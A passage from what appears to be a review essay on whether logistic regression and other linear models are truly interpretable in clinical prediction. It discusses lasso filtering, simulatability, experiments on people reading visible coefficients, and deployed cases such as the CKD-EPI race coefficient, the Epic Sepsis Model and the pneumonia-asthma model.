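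Comparisons within a study deserve more weight than averages across studies. In the literature that *The Ceiling Is in the Channel* (2026) covers, logistic regression typically scores 0.78 to 0.80 and gradient boosting 0.83 to 0.87, but the diseases, sample sizes and predictors differ along with the models. *Systematic reviews of medical machine learning* (2026) calls pooling AUCs across machine-learning studies inappropriate in most settings. This weakens both the stroke and obesity results. The within-study comparisons suggest that on ordinary clinical records the gain is usually small, though not always zero. The newest competitors are tabular foundation models, which are networks trained in advance on many datasets to make predictions from a new table. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) reached the conclusion in its title by comparing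 their predictions with the true risks in a pre-registered simulation.

Researchers can also prefer a linear model for reasons unrelated to explanation. In *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World*, Lin, Hou and colleagues (2026) ask when a linear model will predict better than a flexible one in a new setting. Suppose the true relationship has a linear part that is the same in two hospitals and a curved part that is only 40% as strong in the second. A flexible model trained in the first hospital applies the curved part at full strength in the second, so it is wrong by 60% of that part, while a linear model leaves the curved part out and is wrong by 40%. The squared errors are 0.36 and 0.16, so the linear model predicts better. The two models' errors are equal when the curved part keeps half its strength.

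The proof assumes that patients' measurements have the same distribution in both hospitals, and it guarantees nothing about the linear model if the linear part changes. Where the argument holds, a team could choose the regression for its accuracy alone, without reading its coefficients.

### What authors do with a tie

Giacobbe and colleagues say researchers should prefer an interpretable model to an opaque one when the two perform very similarly. In *Ten quick tips for biomarker discovery and validation analyses using machine learning*, Diaz-Uriarte, Gómez de Lope and colleagues (2022) also suggest breaking ties by interpretability, or by how consistently a method selects the same predictors.

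Some authors follow this advice. In *Comparative Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Predicting Donor Kidney Discard* (2026), an ensemble of four models slightly outperformed logistic regression, but the difference was statistically significant on only one measure. The researchers concluded that simpler models such as logistic regression were attractive candidates for clinical evaluation, partly because they are interpretable. In *Machine learning models for predicting metabolic syndrome to support clinical decision-making*, a study of adults with HIV, logistic regression ranked patients best by a small margin. The researchers advised choosing a model by its interpretability, calibration and intended use as well as its discrimination.

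In both cases interpretability is an argument in the discussion section. Authors can make that argument without interpreting the model, because readers already accept it. These examples don't show how often this happens, since neither Christodoulou and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues report how often authors chose the regression after a tie.

### Transparency taken for granted

In *An explainable machine learning-based clinical decision support system*, Du, Rafferty and colleagues (2022) predicted gestational diabetes, which is diabetes that develops during pregnancy, using data on 484 women in Dublin with overweight or obesity, 71 of whom developed the condition. They compared logistic regression with a random forest, a support vector machine and two boosting methods. They explicitly assumed that logistic regression models "are inherently transparent and explainable", whereas clinicians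 would find it harder to understand how the other four make predictions. They therefore used SHAP only for those four.

Their logistic regression was a typical explainable baseline, and they used cross-validation to choose among lasso, ridge and elastic net penalties. They wanted one model with all the predictors, one for a routine antenatal visit and one for use at home. For all three, the support vector machine, which separates two groups with a boundary that may be curved, had the highest balanced accuracy (the average of the percentages classified correctly among women with the condition and among women without it). The article does not discuss the regression further, and its text gives neither the coefficients nor the intercept.

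Readers get a detailed explanation of the support vector machine, including charts for two women of about the same age. One weighed 99.2 kg, had a fasting glucose of 4.8 mmol/L and had a predicted risk of 0.68. The other weighed 75.5 kg, had a glucose of 4.5 mmol/L and had a predicted risk of 0.34. SHAP attributed more of the difference in risk to glucose than to any other predictor. If the logistic regression also used glucose, multiplying its coefficient by the 0.3 mmol/L difference would have given glucose's contribution on the log-odds scale. Readers could then have compared the two models' explanations of why the women's risks differed.

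Du and colleagues cite the pneumonia model that made asthma look protective to show why explanations matter. According to Tjoa and Guan, that model was a logistic regression, the kind of model that Du and colleagues leave unexplained.

Du and colleagues faced a similar puzzle in their data. Women who developed gestational diabetes had more education on average, probably because better-educated women tended to be older, but published studies disagree about the direction of the association. After consulting clinicians, the researchers removed education from the candidate predictors, partly to avoid confusion in the clinic. That is defensible for a tool that has to work in other countries. It also shows that they expected a predictor's direction to confuse users, and the coefficients of a "transparent" regression raise the same kind of question.

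Other authors make the same assumption in passing. *AI-Derived Reproductive Phenotypes and Explainable ML for Concurrent Early Multimorbidity* (2026) uses logistic regression as the "clinically transparent" reference model beside boosted trees. Hu and colleagues call its coefficients directly interpretable, rate its explainability as high, and list SHAP as something machine-learning models need. They also point out that researchers have not agreed on how to evaluate or compare interpretability across methods. An author comparing five models can report an AUC for each, but has no accepted score for interpretability and has to use a word such as "high" or "transparent" instead.

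The belief is widespread, and the Dublin study is direct evidence that it can determine which models researchers explain. But this is only one study, and other authors may have left out the explanation for other reasons.

### The lasso as a filter

Analysts can also use a linear model to select predictors before the comparison starts. They fit a lasso to all the candidates, keep those with non-zero coefficients, and pass them to a random forest or a boosting model. They then explain this second model with SHAP. The lasso's coefficients determined which predictors the second model could use, but the paper may print only the names of those selected.

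In the surgical example, the forest would receive age, pressure and creatinine, so its SHAP plot would have no row for urea, although urea carries much of the same information as creatinine. Readers might reasonably conclude that urea had been tested and found useless.

The filter can also remove variables that a complex model could use well. Suppose that low and high sodium are equally dangerous and that average values are safe. The best straight line through that U-shape is flat, so the lasso will probably give sodium a coefficient of zero. A random forest could have learned the U-shape, but it never receives the variable. The SHAP plot would describe the forest correctly but mislead readers about which measurements matter.

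Researchers commonly select predictors from the data before fitting, as they did in 41 of the 71 studies (58%) that Christodoulou and colleagues examined. That figure covers every selection method, including simple significance tests. In Zhang and colleagues' review, most teams chose predictors from earlier research and expert knowledge, with help from logistic regression, other statistical methods and importance rankings. Neither review gives a separate figure for the lasso, so they are better evidence that predictor selection is common than that selection with the lasso is.

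The lasso can also select variables for another linear model. In *Development and validation of a machine learning-based model for predicting survival*, a study of a rare bladder cancer, the researchers fitted a lasso version of Cox regression and entered the variables it kept into an ordinary Cox regression. The second regression gives the familiar table of hazard ratios, but the usual confidence intervals are unreliable after lasso selection.

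Filtering predictors properly makes the explanation harder to write. Diaz-Uriarte and colleagues say it is an error to select predictors by their relation to the outcome before cross-validation, because the test patients then influence the choice. The analyst should instead repeat the selection inside every fold. Five-fold cross-validation then gives five lists of predictors, which may differ, and the analyst has to explain how they relate to the final model. The average accuracy over the folds can be reported without this explanation.

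### When explaining is hard work

Software can multiply 300 coefficients by a patient's 300 distances from the reference as easily as it can multiply three, but it is hard to say what the 300 products mean.

This problem is severe in radiomics, which turns medical images into numerical features. Santinha, Pinto dos Santos and colleagues (2024), in *ESR Essentials*, explain that analysts often filter a scan before measuring it, for example to bring out edges, which can raise the number of texture features to several hundred or even thousands. They warn that so many features may make it harder to build an interpretable model, especially with few patients, but cite evidence that models with the added features predict as well as or better than models with only the original ones. Teams that compete on accuracy therefore have a reason to add features that are hard to interpret.

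Santinha and colleagues consider shape and simple brightness features fairly straightforward to interpret and texture features harder. They recommend relating features to biology and colouring the scan to show where a feature is high. Doing this takes far more effort than reporting a coefficient.

Scaled inputs can also make coefficients hard to explain. An analyst can convert a creatinine coefficient back to mg/dL with a single standard deviation, but brightness in most MRI scans has no fixed unit, so analysts may rescale each scan by its own mean and standard deviation. The scaling constants then differ for every patient, and the brightness coefficient can't be converted to a clinical unit.

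Other steps in the pipeline also affect the intercept. Because only 14% of the white women in the Dublin data developed gestational diabetes, Du and colleagues used SMOTE to add artificial cases to the training set. Christodoulou and colleagues object that such corrections distort the proportion of patients with the condition and so give poor risk estimates. If half the training set has the condition, a logistic regression's intercept fits a population where half the women have it. A predicted risk of 34% would then correspond to roughly 8% at the actual rate of 14%. Anyone explaining the regression would have to correct for this before telling a patient her risk.

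The effort of deriving an explanation is a plausible reason for leaving it out in radiomics, genomics and studies of large health databases, where a lasso may keep hundreds of codes, but it is a poor reason for most baselines. The median study in the 2019 review considered 19 predictors, and a table with 19 rows fits easily on a page. In the Dublin study, the regression had fewer than 15 candidate predictors, and the researchers produced SHAP charts for all three support vector machines.

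### When prediction is the only aim

Some authors may have left out the explanation because they did not need one. A model built only to predict has to give accurate risks for new patients, and nobody can establish that by reading its coefficients. Diaz-Uriarte and colleagues write that purely predictive studies need not worry about confounders, and that the only criterion for including a variable is whether it improves the predictions. If the variables were chosen that way, interpreting each odds ratio may do more harm than good. The Framingham dementia paper would have been safer without its comment that a higher body mass index was protective. The resampling experiments also support this view, since they show that a lasso's list of predictors can change while its risk estimates stay fairly similar.

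This position depends on thorough validation, which many studies lack. Only seven of the 71 studies that Christodoulou and colleagues reviewed used external validation, usually on later patients from the same data. Seven others did not validate their models at all. In the newer perinatal review, 11 of the 90 studies reported external validation. The remaining papers give readers neither an explanation to judge nor good evidence that the predictions hold elsewhere.

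Even a careful validation applies only to the settings where it was done. Lin and colleagues note that randomly splitting one hospital's data can reward a rule that works only in that hospital. Coefficients can reveal some of these failures in advance, as the negative weight for asthma would in a hospital that treats asthma patients differently. Giacobbe and colleagues value explanations because they help clinicians spot invalid results quickly.

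The prediction-only view also conflicts with calling the regression the study's interpretable option, because good validation results don't show whether anyone can understand a model. A team that held this view consistently would present the regression as a reference for accuracy, publish the full formula so that others could test it, and make no claim about transparency.

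## Studies of how readers use linear models

Researchers who call a regression transparent are making a claim about its readers, but they seldom test that claim with readers. *Explainable medical imaging AI needs human-centered design* (Chen, Gomez and colleagues, 2022) describes transparency as a relationship between a model and its users, so developers cannot establish it by inspecting the model alone. Only three of the 68 studies of transparent imaging models in its review tested the model with end users. Those were not linear models, but researchers can test a regression in the same way, by checking whether people can predict its output, make better decisions with it and notice its mistakes.

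### Can a person work through the model?

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) questioned the common claim that linear models are interpretable and neural networks are not. One of his tests is simulatability, meaning that a person given the patient's data and the model's parameters could work through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time.

The invented surgical model passes, since its log-odds take only three multiplications and three additions, and one more step gives the risk. At ten seconds per term, the sum takes half a minute. A regression with 300 terms would take 50 minutes, and the largest lasso in Markus and colleagues' study, with 1,436 variables, would take about four hours.

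Lipton says that "reasonable" is subjective, but he thinks human capacity is limited enough that people's judgments of it would differ by at most a few orders of magnitude. He concludes that linear models are not intrinsically interpretable, and that one with enough terms can be less transparent than a compact neural network. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) uses his definition but holds that a linear regression always meets it, which is true only if the reader has unlimited time.

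The number of terms in a model can overstate the work of calculating one patient's risk. In models built on health records, most variables are yes-or-no codes, and a code the patient doesn't have adds nothing. The lasso models in Fridgeirsson and colleagues' comparison had a median of 189 variables, but the calculation for a patient with eight of the codes takes only eight additions. Lipton makes a similar point about decision trees, where a person follows one short path through what may be a very large tree. A clinician could therefore check this patient's risk by hand without knowing what the other 181 coefficients do.

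Lipton's second test is decomposability, which requires every input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive meaning. A regression on texture features or embeddings fails this test even if it is short. Familiar inputs can also be hard to interpret. In Lipton's example, the association between flu vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or weak immunity. Even so, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) treats linear models as decomposable because the size and sign of a weight "directly indicate contribution".

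Researchers have no standard way to measure simulatability, according to *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020). Some have people guess a linear model's output and record how far off the guesses are. Others ask multiple-choice questions about a formula.

### Grote's argument for simple models

The philosopher Thomas Grote gives a reason to expect simple models to help in a clinic. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) thinks medicine needs a better justification for them than scientists' usual preference for the simpler of two theories, other things being equal. He asks whether opaque models hinder reliable performance in new settings and good decisions by clinicians working with models. On decisions, he argues that clinicians who don't know which predictors a model uses can't tell when to override it.

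He compares three responses and finds models that are interpretable by design the most promising. Post hoc explanations may misrepresent the model, and trials of the kind used for drugs give little evidence of how a model will perform in another hospital or for a particular patient.

His support for regression itself is weaker. He distinguishes strong interpretability by design, meaning simple models such as regressions and decision trees, from a moderate form that builds interpretable parts into a deep network. He doubts that the strong form is feasible where deep learning performs extremely well, and his main example is a neural network that compares breast lesions with typical cases. His doubt is reasonable for medical images but less so for ordinary patient records, where Christodoulou and colleagues found that machine learning had no advantage on average in the comparisons with the fewest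 signs of bias.

Grote also says that researchers still have to show that interpretable models bring a clinical benefit. He cites experiments in which people struggled to spot faults even in simple models.

### Experiments with flat prices

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) provides the most direct evidence on how people use linear models. It reports four randomised, pre-registered experiments with 3,800 people recruited online in the United States. Participants estimated the sale prices of flats in one New York neighbourhood with help from a linear regression. They all saw the same eight facts about each flat, such as floor area and distance from the subway, and nearly all saw the same predictions.

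The researchers varied the presentation of the model. Some participants had a model that used only two of the eight facts, and others had one that used all eight. Some saw the coefficients, and others saw only the predicted price. The two-feature model was

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

In the first two experiments, participants practised on ten flats. For each new flat, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. A comparison group had no model.

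| Experiment | People | Guessing the model's output | Following the model on ordinary flats | Correcting its price for a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. New York prices | 1,250 | Best with two visible coefficients | No difference | Worse with visible coefficients |
| 2. Prices cut to typical US levels | 750 | Best with two visible coefficients | No difference | Worse with visible coefficients |
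| 3. Own estimates before seeing the model | 1,000 | Not measured | No difference | No difference |
| 4. Warning about unusual flats for half the people | 800 | Not measured | Not tested | Worse with visible coefficients, unless people had the warning |

Visible coefficients helped people predict the output of the short model. The test statistics for the first experiment imply that showing the coefficients reduced the average guessing error by about 0.6 standard deviations across participants for the short model, but increased it by about 0.2 for the eight-feature model. People who saw all eight coefficients made the worst guesses of any group, although eight is a small number for a clinical lasso. The model gave the total number of rooms a negative weight because it was correlated with the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms, and the researchers suspect that this may have confused people.

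Understanding the model better did not make people more likely to follow it. Participants shown the clear two-feature model departed from its predictions about as much as those shown the opaque eight-feature model. For ordinary flats, their own estimates were less accurate on average than the model's, so they would have done better to copy it. In the first experiment, participants reported slightly more confidence in the clear model, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but did not follow it more closely. The second experiment found no significant difference in confidence. The third measured how far people moved from their first estimate towards the model's, and again found no difference.

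The results on errors contradict Grote's expectation about overriding. The formula overvalued extra bathrooms, so it priced a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms at about $1.5 million. People who could see that the formula added $350,000 per bathroom stayed closer to this inflated price than people who could not. For a less extreme flat, with two bathrooms, the first two experiments found no significant difference.

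The researchers suggest that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the flat's unusual features. People who could predict the model's high price may instead have become anchored to it. In the fourth experiment, nobody had to guess the model's output, yet the difference remained, which favours the first explanation. The difference essentially disappeared when a message pointed out the odd combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

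The coefficients did help the researchers, who could see that the model overvalued bathrooms and used this to design flats on which it would fail. A statistician checking a model before a hospital adopts it is in a similar position, with time to study the formula and no patient waiting.

In a smaller survey, *Partially Interpretable Estimators (PIE)* (2021) asked people to rate how easy models were to understand. A linear model with 14 features was rated harder to understand than a model with six listed contributions and an unexplained part that supplied 10% of the prediction. The differences were small, and the ratings did not measure whether people understood the models correctly.

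### Clinicians and odds ratios

Clinicians usually see a regression as a table of odds ratios. In 2007, Donna Windish, Stephen Huot and Michael Green published the results of a multiple-choice test given to 277 medical residents in the United States. Only 37% could interpret an adjusted odds ratio from a multivariable regression. The residents answered 41% of the questions correctly on average, compared with 72% for a group of fellows and faculty with research training. The survey is old and covers doctors in training, but it tested understanding, which most later studies did not.

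*Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues, 2025) describes four workshops in which the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency brought together a group of regulators, clinicians and data scientists. The group examined a logistic regression, a random forest and a neural network that predicted heart attacks in a dataset of 10,000 synthetic patients. After a short tutorial, participants saw the regression's ten largest odds ratios, which ranged from 53.4 for a history recorded as "angina heart attack" to 1.59 for living in the West Midlands.

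The regulators thought that a simpler model, such as logistic regression, might be more suitable if it performed about as well as the others. The clinicians cared more about overall performance and regulatory approval, and wanted a brief account of the clinical factors behind the predictions. These are preferences, and nobody tested whether the participants could interpret the odds ratios.

The regression's odds ratios could be misread in at least two ways. If someone's risk of a heart attack were 5% without that history, an odds ratio of 53.4 would raise it to 74%, which is about 15 times as high, not 53. The ranking is also hard to interpret. Age came first in the random forest and second in the neural network but was missing from the regression's top ten, probably because of its unit. An odds ratio for a single year of age, such as the surgical model's 1.05, would rank below the odds ratio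 for the West Midlands.

The regulators advised examining several models before choosing one because the three rankings differed. That is sensible, but some of the differences may have come from how the researchers ranked the predictors.

Alattal and colleagues also ran a pilot study of the neural network and its LIME explanations, in which eight other clinicians assessed ten synthetic patients, first alone and then with the network's output. In five of the six cases where their diagnosis differed from the network's, the clinicians changed it to match. Their accuracy improved overall, but they also adopted the network's wrong diagnosis of a high-risk patient.

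The reactions to LIME are still somewhat relevant to regressions, because LIME's bars are the coefficients of a small linear model. The data scientists had thought these charts were simple, but clinicians in the workshops found them hard to interpret and said it would take too long to judge how a combination of factors made a patient high-risk.

Nomograms spare readers the arithmetic, and most of Hong and Hong's volunteers used them correctly. The volunteers classified patients as high or low risk, so the test did not show whether they understood why a patient's risk was high.

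### Trust in other kinds of explanation

Most studies of clinicians concern explanations of complex models, and many measure trust. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, 2024) reviewed ten studies published up to March 2023. Explanations increased trust in five, had no demonstrated effect in three, and could raise or lower it in the other two, depending on factors such as the form of the explanation. Seven of the ten studies dealt with medical images, and none of the interventions listed in the review was a set of regression coefficients. The smallest study had two physicians, and every study had at least a moderate risk of bias, so the five positive results are weak evidence about how clinicians would respond to a lasso model.

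More trust is also not necessarily better. In one of the ten studies, 41 physicians and pharmacists were more inclined to accept chemotherapy recommendations that came with an explanation, but the explanations did not help them recognise wrong recommendations. In another, 223 physicians read X-rays with or without annotations. The annotations improved the accuracy of the non-radiologists but had no meaningful effect on trust.

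*A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) covers 31 evaluations of decision-support systems, typically with fewer than 25 clinicians. More than 80% used post hoc explanations. The survey classifies only two as using models that are interpretable by design, and one of those used decision trees.

The other, MyRiskSurgery, is the closest to the surgical example. It uses generalised linear models and random forests to estimate the risk of complications after surgery, and displays the three features that contribute most. Physicians who each assessed eight to ten cases reclassified patients more accurately with the system, with net improvements of 12% and 16% for the two outcomes the survey reports. They saw the predicted risks as well as the features, so these gains may have come from the risks alone.

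One study in the survey did explain a logistic regression that predicted the onset of diabetes. Its developers used SHAP, and the practitioners found the explanations informative but too complex. They preferred bar charts that compared the patient's measurements with those of other patients and included suggested actions. In a study of 63 clinicians and a boosting model for blood orders before chest surgery, adding a clinical explanation to the SHAP chart increased trust, satisfaction and acceptance.

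### From flat prices to patients

Gambetti and colleagues recommend that studies in medicine test clinicians on real tasks rather than lay participants on simplified ones. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues acknowledge that experts, or people working in medicine, might behave differently from the participants in their study.

Doctors differ from the online participants in ways that could make visible coefficients either less or more of a problem. They know much more about patients than most of the participants know about New York property, and they have often formed an opinion before they look at a risk score. In the third experiment, forming an estimate first removed the disadvantage of visible coefficients. But clinicians often have little time, and a coefficient in log-odds is harder to use than one in dollars because its effect on the risk differs from patient to patient. The experiments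 are therefore good evidence that visible coefficients do not automatically help people catch errors, but they do not establish that coefficients would make a surgeon's decisions worse.

A surgical equivalent of the three-bathroom flat would be a very muscular patient, who can have raised creatinine despite healthy kidneys. The formula would still raise this patient's predicted risk. A surgeon who saw a large contribution from creatinine might question it, or might accept it because the sum was easy to follow. Researchers could test this by giving surgeons a few such patients among their cases and showing them the same regression with the risk alone, with the coefficients, or with each patient's contributions.

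## What deployed models show

Experiments can show whether people notice a fault in a formula within an hour. For formulas used for decades, researchers can also study what users noticed and when. The clearest example is a regression that doctors have applied to millions of patients.

### The race coefficient in kidney function equations

Doctors judge how well the kidneys work by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the volume of fluid that the kidneys filter from the blood each minute, adjusted for body size. Measuring it requires injecting a marker substance and tracking how fast it disappears, so laboratories usually estimate it from creatinine. A healthy young adult has a GFR of about 100. In the United States, patients whose GFR has fallen to 20 can start to build up waiting time for a kidney transplant.

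In 2009 the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration (CKD-EPI) published an equation for estimating glomerular filtration rate (GFR) that became a standard. According to *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation*, the researchers pooled 10 studies that had measured GFR directly, used stepwise regression to select creatinine, age, sex and race as predictors, and then tested the equation on 3,896 people from 16 other cohorts. The equation multiplied the estimate by 1.159 if the patient was Black. Because the regression predicted the logarithm of GFR, this multiplier is e^0.148, where 0.148 is an ordinary coefficient for a yes-or-no predictor. For a 60-year-old man with a creatinine of 1.5 mg/dL, the equation gave 58 if he was Black and 50 if he was not.

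In earlier studies, Black participants had higher creatinine on average than other participants with the same measured GFR. The race coefficient described this difference but did not explain it. *Role of Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate in Clinical Research* attributes the difference more to culture than to biology.

The race coefficient in the 2009 equation for estimating kidney function was public from the start, and anyone could work out from it that the equation raised a Black patient's estimate by 16%. An equation from 1999 already had a multiplier of about 1.2, and many laboratory reports printed two results, one for Black patients and one for everyone else. Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston dropped the adjustment in 2017, but criticism became widespread only in 2019 and 2020, when articles in leading journals questioned it and medical students campaigned against it.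 The critics relied on the published coefficient, but it had been available for about ten years by then, so publication alone did not produce the criticism.

In 2021 CKD-EPI researchers refitted the equation without race:

eGFR = 142 × min(Scr/κ, 1)^α × max(Scr/κ, 1)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age × 1.012 [if female]

Here eGFR is the estimated GFR and Scr is creatinine in mg/dL. κ is 0.7 for women and 0.9 for men, and α is −0.241 for women and −0.302 for men. The man's creatinine is above 0.9, so the first bracket equals 1 and the second gives (1.5/0.9)^−1.2, or 0.54. Multiplying by 142 and by 0.69 for his age gives an eGFR of 53, whatever his race. Deleting the race multiplier from the old equation would have given 50 for every such man. Refitting also changed the other coefficients, and the new estimate lies between the two old ones.

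The refit reversed the direction of the error for Black participants and increased the error for others. Lesley Inker and other CKD-EPI researchers compared both equations with measured GFR in 2021. The old equation overestimated GFR by a median of 3.7 in Black participants and 0.5 in others. The new one underestimates it by 3.6 in Black participants and overestimates it by 3.9 in others. *CYSTATIN C*, a review of kidney monitoring in diabetes, reports errors in the same directions. It adds that the European federation of laboratory medicine still supports the 2009 equation, but without the separate value for Black patients.

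Small differences matter most near a threshold. A Black patient whose unadjusted estimate was 18 got 20.9 after the multiplication, above the cutoff of 20, and could not start building up waiting time for a transplant. The same happened to Black patients with unadjusted estimates between about 17.3 and 20. In January 2023 the US transplant network told hospitals to correct the waiting times of Black candidates whom the old equations had delayed. The Associated Press reported that by March 2024 more than 14,000 candidates had gained an average of two years. A lower estimate can also disadvantage patients, since doctors reduce or withhold some drugs when GFR is low.

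The change has less effect away from the thresholds. *Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification* compared the equations in a multiethnic cohort in Amsterdam. The 2021 equation classified more participants of Ghanaian and African Surinamese origin as having kidney disease, and fewer of the others, but the two equations gave the same result for about 99% of participants.

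### The Epic Sepsis Model

Hospitals that bought the first Epic Sepsis Model had no published formula to examine, whereas kidney specialists could look up the coefficient they came to object to. Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the body's organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals installed it. It was a penalised logistic regression, a type of model that surveys of explainable AI list as interpretable by design.

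In 2021, Andrew Wong and other researchers at the University of Michigan published an external validation of Epic's sepsis model. It covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients, and 2,552 of the stays (7%) involved sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%), of which only 843, about one in eight, involved sepsis. It missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases (67%). The main purpose of an alert is to catch patients with sepsis whom doctors have not treated with antibiotics in time, and the model caught only 183 of them.

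Other hospitals got different results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUCs in external validations ranged from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83.

Researchers later learned that the predictors included antibiotics. Doctors usually order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so the model's predictions partly reflected that suspicion. With a hypothetical coefficient of 1.5 for an antibiotic order, a patient's predicted risk would rise from 5% to 19% when the doctor placed the order, and the alert would arrive after the decision it was meant to prompt. A clinician who saw antibiotics in a list of coefficients could have raised this objection before any hospital used the model.

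*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) lists the antibiotics, outcome labels that were not based on clinical criteria, and limited generalisability as possible reasons for the poor results and for the gap between Epic's figures and everyone else's. Without the coefficients, outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

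Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the first version had fixed coefficients, whereas the second is an ensemble of decision trees trained on each hospital's own records. Wong and colleagues ran both on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The new version had a higher AUC at every site, ranging from 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. But at a threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases, staff would still have to check 21 to 35 of its alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis within the next 12 hours. The score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 across sites.

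In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version of Epic's model, and more than 100 organisations were still using the first. Epic had replaced a regression that outsiders could not inspect with a more complicated model that predicts better. Hospitals that switched lost very little transparency, because the linear form was of no use without the coefficients.

### The pneumonia models and asthma

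The well-known pneumonia model that made asthma look protective was never used on patients. It came from a 1990s research project that compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression. Another method produced readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowers the risk of death. The team asked doctors about it and learned that patients with asthma died less often because they received intensive care.

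The researchers presumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern. They could have tried to remove it, but they worried that the network might have learned similar patterns that no rule had revealed. They chose the less accurate regression instead.

In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with records of 14,199 patients and found the asthma effect again. Tjoa and Guan describe the model as a logistic regression, but the one that *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) reproduces is a close relative, a generalised additive model with a few pairwise interactions. Instead of multiplying each predictor by a coefficient, it adds up curves:

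log-odds = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + a few terms for pairs of predictors

A curve for a yes-or-no predictor has only two points, so the asthma term can be read exactly like a coefficient.

An example with invented numbers shows why the asthma term was both correct and dangerous. Suppose 11% of pneumonia patients without asthma die. Patients with asthma would die at a rate of 15% on an ordinary ward, but they go to intensive care, where 5% die. A logistic regression with asthma as its only predictor gives it a coefficient of about −0.85, which correctly turns 11% into 5%. A hospital that used the model to decide who could safely go home would send patients with asthma home first, and at least 15% of them would die.

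Because the asthma term was visible, an expert could also change it, whereas a neural network would have had no single term to edit. The expert could set the term to zero, or add the missing information about care as a predictor and refit the model, which would probably make the term positive. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), a paper on a tool for editing such models, takes the first option and calls it conservative, since asthma probably raises the risk. It also uses the tool to smooth the age curve, where the predicted probability of death rose by 4.89% between ages 86 and 87.

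### Can validation replace explanation?

Some experts think hospitals should ask for proof that a model works instead of an account of how it works. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine has long relied on treatments whose mechanism nobody understood, such as aspirin, because trials showed they helped. Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in 2021 that current explanation methods are too unreliable to justify individual decisions, and that thorough validation is a better safeguard.

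The sepsis model partly supports them. Reading its coefficients could have raised a suspicion about antibiotics, but only a test on patients could show that it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and raised seven false alerts for every correct one. Many hospitals had installed it without having the formula or testing it locally.

The pneumonia model is the strongest evidence that accuracy checks can miss unsafe predictions. It predicted that 5% of patients with asthma would die. The usual validation on held-out patients would confirm this, even if accuracy were checked separately for those with asthma, because they too would have gone to intensive care. Setting the asthma term to zero would make the model safer to use, although the model would score worse on these records.

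A randomised trial of the model in use could reveal the problem, and people who think validation is enough could say they mean this kind of validation. But to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between death rates of 15% and 5%, the trial would need about 140 patients with asthma in each arm. If one pneumonia patient in ten has asthma, that is 2,800 patients in all. About 14 more patients with asthma would die in the arm that followed the model. The 1990s team found the problem by reading one rule and asking a doctor about it.

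Validation also requires deciding what to test. The usual research definition of sepsis requires a doctor to have ordered a culture and antibiotics, so a model that uses antibiotic orders can look accurate by detecting part of the definition. Wong and colleagues checked for this by discarding every prediction made after the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis. The new version's AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, while the old version's performance fell below a moderate level. A hospital that knew the model used antibiotic orders would have had an obvious reason to run this check.

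With the kidney equation, too, critics objected mainly to using race at all and to how the higher estimates affected patients' access to care, rather than to inaccuracy. The race coefficient had passed internal and external validation, and simply removing it would have made the estimates for Black patients less accurate. Validation then gave the critics the size of the errors with and without the coefficient, which they could not have worked out from the coefficient itself.

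London's argument is much stronger for a deep network that reads scans, where an explanation may be wrong, than for a regression, where the coefficients are exact and easy to print. But a reader still needs to know how hospitals treated the patients in the data to interpret those coefficients. People who knew about pneumonia care thought the asthma term looked wrong, but for a decade most users of the kidney coefficient thought it looked normal.

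### What US rules ask developers to show

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software can be a device. A 2016 law exempts software that supports clinicians' decisions if it meets four criteria. Under the fourth, clinicians must be able to review the basis of a recommendation for themselves, so that they do not mainly rely on the software. In guidance that it reissued on 29 January 2026, the FDA recommends giving them:

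- the purpose of the software, its intended users and the patients it is for
- the inputs, why they are relevant and how to obtain them
- a plain-language summary of the method, the data behind it and the results of validation
- information about the individual patient, including any missing or unexpected values

The guidance covers simple regression. It names "statistical modeling" beside AI as an example of a method, and it applies however simple the software is and whether or not it is proprietary. It does not call for coefficients or contributions. The closest it comes is noting that clinicians will understand a recommendation better if they can see how the software applied its logic to the patient, which a list of contributions would show well. It also suggests that some developers may need to test whether users can understand what they are shown.

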